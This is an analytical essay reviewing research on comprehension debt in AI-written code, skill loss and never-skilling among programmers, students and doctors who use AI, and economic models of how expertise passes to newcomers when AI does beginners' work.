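Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of "technical debt" in 1992, and programmers use it for the extra work that shipping immature code quickly creates later. "Cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" extend the metaphor to a lack of understanding. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system over time. Other writers use the term for a different problem, the decline of an individual's skill or mental effort.

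*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) gives the most useful definition of cognitive debt, which is the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. A team can therefore leave a throwaway script unread without incurring cognitive debt. But a hospital's programmers have cognitive debt if they don't know why their software rejects certain doses, even if the software has never failed.

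Suppose a team can carefully read 2,000 lines of new code a day, and its agents write 10,000. After 50 working days, the team has 400,000 lines that nobody has read carefully. If the agents keep the code working and explain it on request, the team may never need to read those lines. Otherwise, the team won't find out how much of the code it needs to understand until something breaks.

People have long maintained software they did not fully understand. Developers copied solutions from the website Stack Overflow without following them, and no large system has ever needed one person who understood all of it. AI could make this problem worse. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) describes a possible spiral in which AI produces more code while people understand less of it, and both make the theory of the system harder to maintain. Its interviews with people who build scientific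 software suggest that such theories grow out of conversations between people who know the science, the code and the daily operation of the system. If an agent fixes the code without involving these people, they may have less reason to talk.

There is little direct evidence on the size of the debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that empirical studies of how well people understand particular pieces of software are still rare. Most measurements are of the code itself.

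### How well AI-written code holds up

Early comparisons were unfavourable to AI. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) collects several of them. In one, AI-generated code contained 63% more "code smells" on average than human code. These are patterns, such as duplicated passages or overlong functions, that aren't faults in themselves but often make a program hard to change. Another found that AI tools sped up development only temporarily, because growing complexity then slowed it. Several studies found more security weaknesses in AI-generated code.

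Much of the evidence on code quality came from controlled settings, where nobody had to maintain the code afterward. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 sets of proposed changes from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people, all in the same real projects over the same period. It follows each accepted change for 90 days and measures likely defects, ease of maintenance, later rewriting and how often people undid a change. On several of these measures, the agents differed more from one another than from people.

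This is a good reason to distrust general statements about "AI-written code". If one agent's work holds up much better than another's, some of the problems come from particular tools, and developers can fix those problems. But the comparison doesn't show that agents could manage without people. Human reviewers helped decide which changes to accept, so the later record partly reflects their judgement. Ninety days is also short compared with the ten years over which Naur's compiler deteriorated.

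*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) follows code for longer, checking whether problems introduced in 302,600 AI-written changes were still present in the latest version of each project. It concludes that AI assistants create hidden maintenance work and that projects need stronger quality checks. It leaves debt in architecture and documentation, the kinds closest to what worried Naur, to future work. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) treats how debt builds up over successive releases as a separate question from how good a single fix is. That seems right, because a hundred reasonable fixes can still produce a program with no clear design.

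Reviewers also have far more to read. One public dataset records close to a million sets of changes that agents proposed in under a year, across more than 100,000 projects. At 15 minutes each, reviewing a million would take 250,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for 125 people. That is modest for the whole software industry, but a small project may have only one or two people who know it well enough to review anything. Agents can also make reviews harder. Studies cited in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* found that agents often submit insufficient tests, and that they struggle when reviewers ask for repeated revisions.

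### Could agents maintain programs by themselves?

One reply to Naur is that an agent can build a theory of a program whenever it needs one, by reading the whole program, studying the history of changes, running experiments and writing new tests. Google's overnight run on a large Python program suggests that agents can already do some of this. Unlike the second group in Naur's compiler story, an agent can reread all the documentation before every change.

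Naur also gives this reply some unintended support. He thought that nobody could rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, so he recommended that a new team taking over a program whose original team had dissolved discard its text and solve the problem afresh. Few companies could afford this in 1985, but it becomes a realistic way to maintain a program if agents can rewrite one overnight.

So far, though, agents seem better at tidying code than at rethinking it. People restructuring a program make many kinds of change to its design, but a study of agents found mostly superficial edits, such as adding or modifying annotations. Similarly, Hales reports that pruning cut Math Inc's formal proof about sphere packing from about 500,000 lines to 200,000, but the remaining code was still the untidy code that Bessis complained about. Both examples may soon be out of date, since companies can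 train agents to produce better designs.

Better agents won't help if they have no way to find out why a piece of code exists. Suppose a payments program waits three seconds before retrying a failed transfer, because one bank's system charges customers twice if the retry comes sooner. If nobody wrote this down, an agent told to make the program faster may remove the wait, and some customers will pay twice even though every test passes. CACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers* makes the general point that such context is often scattered across documents or known only to a system's architects.

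But a newly hired human programmer could make the same mistake. The customers needed someone who remembered the bank's fault, and an agent could have done so if it had maintained the program from the start and recorded every decision. Agents may be better at this than people, who forget and change jobs. As with laboratory know-how, the danger is greatest during a handover, when people may leave before anyone has recorded what they know.

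Some of the people needed to maintain software won't be programmers. A pharmacist may know why a hospital's software must never round a dose up, and an accountant may know why a report has to close on a particular day. If AI agents become good enough at software design, a company might be able to maintain its software without anyone who can write code, as long as it keeps people who understand what the software is for and notice when it does the wrong thing.

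## Does relying on AI weaken technical skills or stop people gaining them?

People who check AI's work mostly learned how by doing that kind of work themselves. If AI takes it over, they may lose the skill through lack of use (skill atrophy). People who start later may never acquire it, because AI does the tasks they would have learned from. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, Ke and colleagues (2026) named this "never-skilling" in an article about medical trainees, but said there is no direct evidence from medical training.

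A surgeon whose technique has faded can probably recover some of it with practice, but someone who never learned the technique has nothing to recover. Most evidence on whether AI stops people gaining skills comes from experiments in which people spent about an hour learning something, while the best-known evidence on whether it weakens existing skills comes from the records of experienced doctors.

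### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 software developers had to learn Trio, a library (a ready-made collection of code) that helps a Python program do several things at once. All of them used Python every week, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio.

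Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. In the other, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

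The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms, although Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% reduction. The exact size is slightly uncertain because the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

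The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, probably because the AI group had less practice at it. The typical developer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical developer without AI. Developers could learn what the quiz tested by working through some of these errors. For example, Trio raises an error if a programmer passes it the result of calling a function instead of the function itself, and anyone who works out why has learned something about how Trio starts tasks.

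People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so the amount of typing didn't seem to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
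| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, but the groups are tiny and the developers chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may be curious enough to learn well under any conditions, so the trial doesn't show how much someone who normally delegates everything would gain from being made to ask questions.

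The study also measured learning over about an hour, with a quiz immediately afterwards. The developers earned a flat fee, were told to work fast, and didn't need Trio for their jobs. Someone who used the library at work for months might learn the missing concepts later, or might keep delegating to AI and never need them. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the study doesn't resolve whether an immediate quiz predicts longer-term skill. The company sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

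### Working with an agent

The AI assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study ran on GPT-4o and answered questions in a sidebar. Today's agents need far less input from the user. Shen and Tamkin expected such tools to reduce learning further, because people wouldn't have to work out what to ask.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code. Both tools used GPT-4.1, which is also far behind current models.

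The students with the agent built better games in less time than those with the chatbot, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 means the average agent user scored below about 79% of the chatbot users.

Students who reviewed and accepted the agent's changes one file at a time understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but less than the average student who had written code with the chatbot. This casts some doubt on the idea that people can let AI write the code and keep their understanding by reviewing it, though only seven students reviewed that carefully.

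Balepur and colleagues then took the agent away and asked everyone to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The former agent users did slightly better, because they began with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code, the former agent users did worse.

With the agent's help, students who knew little about web programming built games as good as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their own games less well. A teacher or employer who saw only the games couldn't have told the two groups apart.

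This experiment tested how well students understood one program, which Balepur and colleagues distinguish from learning skills that carry over to the next one. A student might forget how this game works and still have become a better programmer. So the result mainly supports the worry about comprehension debt. It supports the worry about never-skilling only if people learn to program largely by understanding the programs they make. Most of the students realised they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

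### Answers and hints

The clearest sign that the AI's design matters comes from school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help while they practised. Some had a plain version of GPT-4, which would simply solve a problem. Others had a tutor built on the same model that gave hints and held back the solution. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, reports that the plain version raised practice grades by 48%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version did 17% worse than students who had never had AI (a relative fall, unlike the one in the Trio trial). The tutor largely prevented this loss.

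Since both versions used GPT-4, the harm can't have come from the model alone. A student who gets a full solution can skip the steps that the exam will test, while a student who gets a hint still has to do most of them. The experiment covered one subject in one school system. Teenagers may be more tempted to skip the work than professionals whose jobs depend on it, although deadlines may push professionals to skip it too.

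A drop in performance after AI is removed doesn't always mean that people failed to learn. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three. In their first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid being excluded by asking it for answers. A second experiment, with 585 people, fixed this flaw by testing everyone without AI beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with scores of 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for those who had not.

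In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions, so the people who had asked for answers had probably become less willing to try, or had missed practice that would have refreshed their memory. Liu and colleagues found that they also skipped more problems. This matters if the habit lasts, but the experiment ended a few minutes later and didn't test that.

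Other experiments show gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. The students who had used AI did better on a test without it straight afterwards. A week later the gain was smaller, remaining for students who had used AI as a tutor and fading for those who had it write for them. Riva and colleagues also describe a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from a good interactive class. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less-educated participants did better on a follow-up test without AI if they had worked with it before, though the test came immediately after the task.

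Whether AI harms learning seems to depend on whether it removes the work that builds the skill, which would reconcile these results. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI saved students time on writing, and they spent more time reading and looking things up. The test was about the topic, so the work AI removed would have taught them little of what they needed. In the Trio trial, AI removed the errors, which were probably what taught people to debug. It may be hard to know in advance which work builds a skill, since few people would have guessed that error messages were valuable.

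There is less evidence over longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tracked mathematics students from 2020 to 2025. On problems that AI could easily solve, students began finishing faster, but only when unsupervised. They also remembered less when tested under supervision. The retention figures come from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions, which rules out the software choosing harder questions for some students. Random assignment doesn't rule out the effects of other changes in students' lives over those five years, but AI is a likely cause because students sped up only when unsupervised.

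*Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks. Students who regularly had to recall the material did better than those who studied with AI however they liked. The obvious way to preserve learning is therefore to make people attempt a problem before they get help, but learners often won't do that on their own. An experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), may point to the same problem. People improved least when AI help was cheap, although the difference was small and may have been due to chance.

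### Experienced doctors

The main evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the system with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

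The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. A fall this large would rarely occur by chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But this was an observational study comparing two periods, with no group of clinics that went without AI throughout. Something else may have changed that winter, such as which patients came in or how busy the doctors were. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, though they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference. A fall within three months also looks more like a change in attention than the loss of a skill built up over decades. A doctor who is used to seeing the AI draw a box around each growth may search the screen less thoroughly without it.

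Later studies have not replicated the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% while they had it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were neither better nor worse than when they started.

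Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors got worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once AI is gone. That would be good news, because the doctors would still have the skill and would only have fallen out of the habit of using it. A less comforting explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors may have largely ignored the AI, and so never became dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it.

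Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. Over three years, its doctors used AI for some patients and not for others, much as in Poland, and their detection rate without AI didn't decline. That counts against the idea that switching between working with and without AI always harms performance. But doctors also gain experience in three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

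A detection rate may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. If so, AI could, while in use, make doctors worse at the most important part of their job, and a study of their unaided detection rate would not detect this.

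As of October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That warning is worth following up, but two later studies found no decline, so it can't support a general claim that AI erodes expert skill. The Polish study also involved an image-recognition system, and spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from designing a program or choosing a research question.

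### Lawyers, programmers and scientists

In the longest randomised trial of professionals described by Riva and colleagues, which lasted three months, Autor and colleagues gave an AI drafting assistant to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. The assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. At the end, all the lawyers marked up a document without AI, which was a different task from the drafting. Those who had used the assistant did better overall, but the benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, and junior lawyers showed no average gain.

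So three months with AI didn't make these lawyers worse. But the juniors' better drafts didn't show that they were learning faster, though a supervisor might have thought so. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to notice what was good in the AI's drafts and adopt it. Call-centre workers also seem to have learned from AI, since they kept part of their gains in speed when the system went down. Perhaps this was because the AI had been trained on the best workers' conversations and passed on their methods.

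Researchers have gathered plenty of data on experienced programmers, but hardly any of it measures their skill without AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026) covers two years of activity by 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote and changed much more code, relied more on code from elsewhere and switched more often between tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers for 28 months, until AI was writing most of their code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), professionals describe a modest shift in their work towards checking. None of these studies tested whether the developers could still write or debug a difficult program alone.

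There is no comparable test of researchers either. Among the main studies that Riva and colleagues list, only the one by Hao and colleagues looked at scientists, and it counted publications, citations and topics. Those counts don't measure whether a biologist who publishes more papers with AI is getting better or worse at designing experiments.

Older automation gives some reason to expect atrophy over longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had once used these skills at work, so this is a clearer case of atrophy than the Polish doctors' three months. But the study covers one group of accountants and routine tasks.

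### Is the lost skill still needed?

Forgetting a skill is harmless if nobody needs it any more. Few people mind that satellite navigation has made them worse at reading maps. A student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI could build the website. That's a fair question if AI can also maintain and check the website.

Shen and Tamkin partly anticipated this objection. Their quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to supervise AI. They left out writing code because a programmer can fix a syntax mistake with a quick search. The AI group fell furthest behind the others on debugging, so people who use AI to avoid errors may be getting less practice at debugging, which they would need to catch the AI's errors.

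This reply is strongest when AI is good but not yet better than the people checking it. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI. In another study they cite, the most skilled quarter of workers, working with an AI agent, outperformed the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, while the least skilled quarter did so in 27%. (The researchers estimated skill from the same results, which exaggerates the contrast.) A person who can't do the task well seems to add little by supervising the AI, and may do harm by overruling correct answers.

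Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI makes 20 serious mistakes in every 1,000 changes to a program. A reviewer who catches 70% of them misses six. If the reviewer's skill declines until they catch only 50%, they miss ten. With a better AI that makes only two mistakes per 1,000 changes, the same decline adds less than one missed mistake. On this arithmetic, the loss of skill matters less as AI improves. But the mistakes that a better AI still makes may be the subtle ones. If even a fully skilled reviewer catches hardly any of those, the company should spend its money on something other than reviewers.

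People can check some AI work with Lean or software tests, without the skill that AI replaced. The case for preserving human debugging skills is stronger where nobody has written down what the software should do, or where a mistake could kill someone. The case also depends on how often AI is unavailable. A hospital that loses its AI for one afternoon a year needs some doctors who can work without it, but probably not every doctor.

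Skills can also be useful beyond the task they were learned for. A programmer who has spent years fixing errors may design programs that are less likely to have them. None of the experiments tested for such benefits, which would appear slowly and in different work. If these benefits are large, a quiz on Trio understates what people lose when AI does their debugging.

### Years of use, and whole fields

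Nobody has randomly assigned professionals to work with or without AI for several years and then compared what they can do alone. Such a trial may no longer be possible, because it is hard to stop people from using AI. When Shen and Tamkin first piloted their experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after firmer instructions. A company would find it even harder to keep half of its programmers from using AI for several years.

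An easier study would give the same professionals a difficult task without AI once a year. Without a comparison group, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from ageing or changes in the job, but a steep fall in debugging skill would still be worth knowing about. Employers could compare people who delegate everything to AI with people who mostly ask it questions. They could also test whether a few weeks of practice restores a lost skill, to see if atrophy is a lasting problem or just an inconvenience.

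Researchers are even further from measuring the effects on a field's progress. Riva and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) in which accurate AI advice can make people put so much less effort into learning that their shared knowledge erodes. Each person makes good decisions with the AI's help, but everyone has less general knowledge to draw on. This could happen under the model's assumptions, but nobody has yet observed it in a real field.

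Technical progress may depend more on the skill of the best experts than on average skill. If 10,000 programmers become worse at debugging but the best 200 become better, software might improve faster. The patent lawyers fit this pattern, since the seniors gained from AI and the juniors didn't. But the seniors learned their trade before they had AI, as did nearly every expert now working in mathematics, science or software. A field could advance for a decade or more on their skill, and its output in those years wouldn't show whether anyone was learning to replace them.

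## How does expertise pass to newcomers when AI does the beginners' work?

Nearly all of today's experts began as juniors, doing simple work for someone who knew more. Lawyers review contracts and look up precedents for years before they advise clients. Passing expertise from one generation to the next has depended on such work. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, call entry-level tasks "the curriculum" through which people later become productive.

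Juniors also pay for their training with this work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a new associate's contract review. The fees cover the cost of teaching the associate, who accepts lower pay in return for learning the job. The economist Gary Becker observed that firms don't want to pay for skills that are useful at other firms, because a rival can hire the worker once the training is over. If the junior's work covers the cost during the training, the firm loses little when the junior leaves.

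Suppose a company pays a trainee programmer $60,000 a year and spends $40,000 worth of senior staff time on teaching. The trainee's simple work is worth $110,000, so the company comes out $10,000 ahead. If AI takes over most of that work and the trainee's remaining work is worth $50,000, the company loses $50,000 a year, or $150,000 over three years of training.

The training might still be worth several times its cost to society. If a trained programmer produces $40,000 a year more than an untrained one for 20 years, the gain is $800,000. But the programmer can take the skill to a rival, so the company can't count on getting its $150,000 back. The programmer could cover the loss by working for $10,000 a year, but few people can live on that, and borrowing is hard because a bank can't repossess a skill. So neither the company nor the programmer pays for the training.

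### When training stops paying for itself

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this kind of bargain survives. In their model, AI does the most basic work, so juniors have to know more before they are useful, but AI may also make fully trained people more productive. If a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, training is certain to stay at least as profitable as before. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, the senior has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI can end training altogether.

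A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A fully trained person produces $100,000 a year. The trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever their current knowledge is worth. Both sides discount future money at 10% a year. To keep the trainee from leaving, the senior has to hold some knowledge back, so a trainee with s years still to go can produce at most:

$100,000 · e^(−0.1·s)

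If the whole training lasts T years, the senior's profit in today's money is:

T · $100,000 · e^(−0.1·T)

This comes to $303,000 for five years, $368,000 for ten and $271,000 for twenty. Ten years is the most profitable length. At the start of those ten years, the senior teaches the trainee, for free, enough to produce about $37,000, which is $100,000 divided by e.

AI that can do $20,000 worth of work a year changes nothing, because the senior was already giving that much knowledge away. If AI can do $60,000 worth, the senior has to teach the trainee to that level before getting any useful work, and has less knowledge left to sell.

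| Work AI can do alone | Output of a fully trained person | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $100,000 | 5.0 | 10 years | $368,000 |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 5 years | $306,000 |
| $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 | 1 year | $95,000 |
| $90,000 | $270,000 | 3.0 | 10 years | $993,000 |

If taking on a trainee costs the firm a fixed $200,000, the firm stops training when AI's output reaches $90,000, even though a trained person is still better than AI. It starts training again if AI also raises a trained person's output to $270,000. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes these two effects as a race.

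A field could stop training experts while it still needs them. A company could estimate how much its experts still add by comparing what its best people produce using AI with what AI produces alone, though the result might change with every new model. If AI alone comes to produce as much as experts using AI, apprenticeships end, but the field no longer needs apprentices to maintain its output.

### Learning from a less skilled expert

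Garicano and Rayo's model covers one senior and one junior. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, asks what happens to later generations. In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. An expert needs more than one novice, so the best experts each train more than one successor, while the least skilled find it unprofitable to hire and train none. Average skill therefore rises, which is the model's only source of long-run growth.

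When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. Nobody loses a job, but the novices these experts no longer need go to work for less skilled experts and learn less. In Ide's numerical example, machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over, and the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Each generation, output is multiplied by the number of novices per expert raised to the power θ, which measures how common exceptionally skilled experts are. With θ at 0.5, growth falls from 30% per generation to about 10%.

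Output still jumps by 68% at first, because machines are better at the tasks and the displaced novices allow more experts to produce. If output without the new automation starts at 100, Ide's formulas give:

| Generations since automation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output without it | 100 | 130 | 170 | 222 | 289 |
| Output with it | 168 | 184 | 202 | 221 | 242 |

If a generation lasts ten years, the automated economy produces more than the one without automation for almost thirty years, so anyone judging automation by its results would approve of it for most of a career. But with future output discounted at about 4% a year, the total value of the automated economy's output is more than a sixth lower, even before subtracting the cost of the extra machines.

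Some evidence, though not from studies of AI, suggests that it matters whom people learn from. Ide cites work by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) on a large American company that closed its offices and later reopened them. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Oyer (2006) found that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research.

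The slowdown isn't inevitable in Ide's model. If machines save experts enough supervision time, the best experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing also doesn't harm their learning. Ide assumes that all skill comes from people and that machines only do routine tasks, but mentions that AI might encode tacit knowledge and help novices learn it, which could change the result.

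Afrouzi and colleagues add that AI can help experienced people create new kinds of work for beginners. In their model, an economy where learning is important enough can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI leads to more new tasks, more learning and more skilled managers, who create further tasks. In the other, cheaper AI takes away the tasks people learn from, until learning stops. Which state the economy reaches depends on what firms expect one another to do. Individual firms have little reason to protect learning, since the skills their juniors gain mostly benefit other employers.

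### Knowledge that everyone shares

Much of what beginners learn comes from people they never meet. A programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution on Stack Overflow, where it helps others for years. If an AI agent fixes the bug instead, the programmer is just as satisfied but may not post anything. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use the model that Riva and colleagues describe to show what happens when many people leave such problems to AI.

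In the model, learning gives people both knowledge of their own situation and general knowledge that everybody shares, but AI advice replaces only the first. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reduces this to a rule that next year's stock of shared knowledge is what hasn't gone out of date plus what people's learning adds.

Suppose a tenth of the stock of general knowledge goes out of date each year and learning adds 8 points. The stock settles at 80, where it gains and loses 8 points a year. If AI halves the amount people learn, the stock falls toward 40. But people get less out of learning when they have less general knowledge to build on, so they learn even less, and the stock may keep falling past 40. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people cut their effort sharply enough and AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, so better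 AI can leave people worse off in the long run.

The model's conclusion depends mainly on how sharply people would cut their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the paper presenting the model doesn't estimate this. A medical student, for example, has to pass exams however good AI becomes. In professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it, according to Stone Center's summary of the work, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it belongs to a cohort of identical people, so it leaves out older people who can pass on what they know.

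In the model, human learning is also an important source of what AI knows. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some knowledge of its own, the collapse is no longer total, but the same forces remain as long as AI can't fully replace human effort. The proofs of 2026 make that limit harder to take for granted in mathematics. If AI can keep adding general knowledge without people, the model gives little reason to expect output to stall, though people's own understanding could still shrink.

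A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), described by Kallel and El Louadi, found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Litt noticed a similar decline on MathOverflow. But some of the reasoning people once posted on these sites may still exist in private chats and company documents, where newcomers would have more trouble finding it.

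### When documents survive but the experts are gone

Gowers's thought experiment about a world without mathematicians assumed that papers are of little use without people who can read them. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a real case in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody had managed to build a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had never built one wasn't enough.

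Collins studied only a handful of laboratories, whose scientists could always visit one another. That would be impossible if the whole field had stopped work. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers about such a case for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if design work stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, people could in a sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons, even though the documents survived. Someone who wanted the weapons later would have to reinvent part of the design.

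Part of their evidence is how long countries took to copy the first bombs. The Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but didn't test a bomb until 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, decided to build its own in 1947 and tested it in 1952. These delays don't measure tacit knowledge very well, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. But both succeeded, which suggests that knowledge lost with experts can be recovered after a delay.

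Fabian Waldinger's work on Nazi Germany comes closer to measuring how expertise is passed on. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, and about 18% of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts. Some departments lost several leading mathematicians and others lost none, while their libraries and journals stayed in place. Waldinger could therefore compare the departments' doctoral students before and after the dismissals.

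In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors cut a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. The student's work also received 6.3 fewer lifetime citations. Some of this may come from losing an influential supporter on the job market rather than a teacher, but that is less likely to explain a worse dissertation.

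Established researchers seem to have coped much better. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no evidence that scientists who stayed in Germany became less productive after their departments lost colleagues. This is consistent with the worry that a field can maintain its output while its students learn less.

Neither the laser builders nor the German students could ask questions of an AI trained on the whole literature. Researchers could fairly easily test how much difference this makes. They could give competent engineers the papers on a difficult instrument they had never built, let half of them use AI, and compare how many in each half got it working.

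### Who still hires beginners

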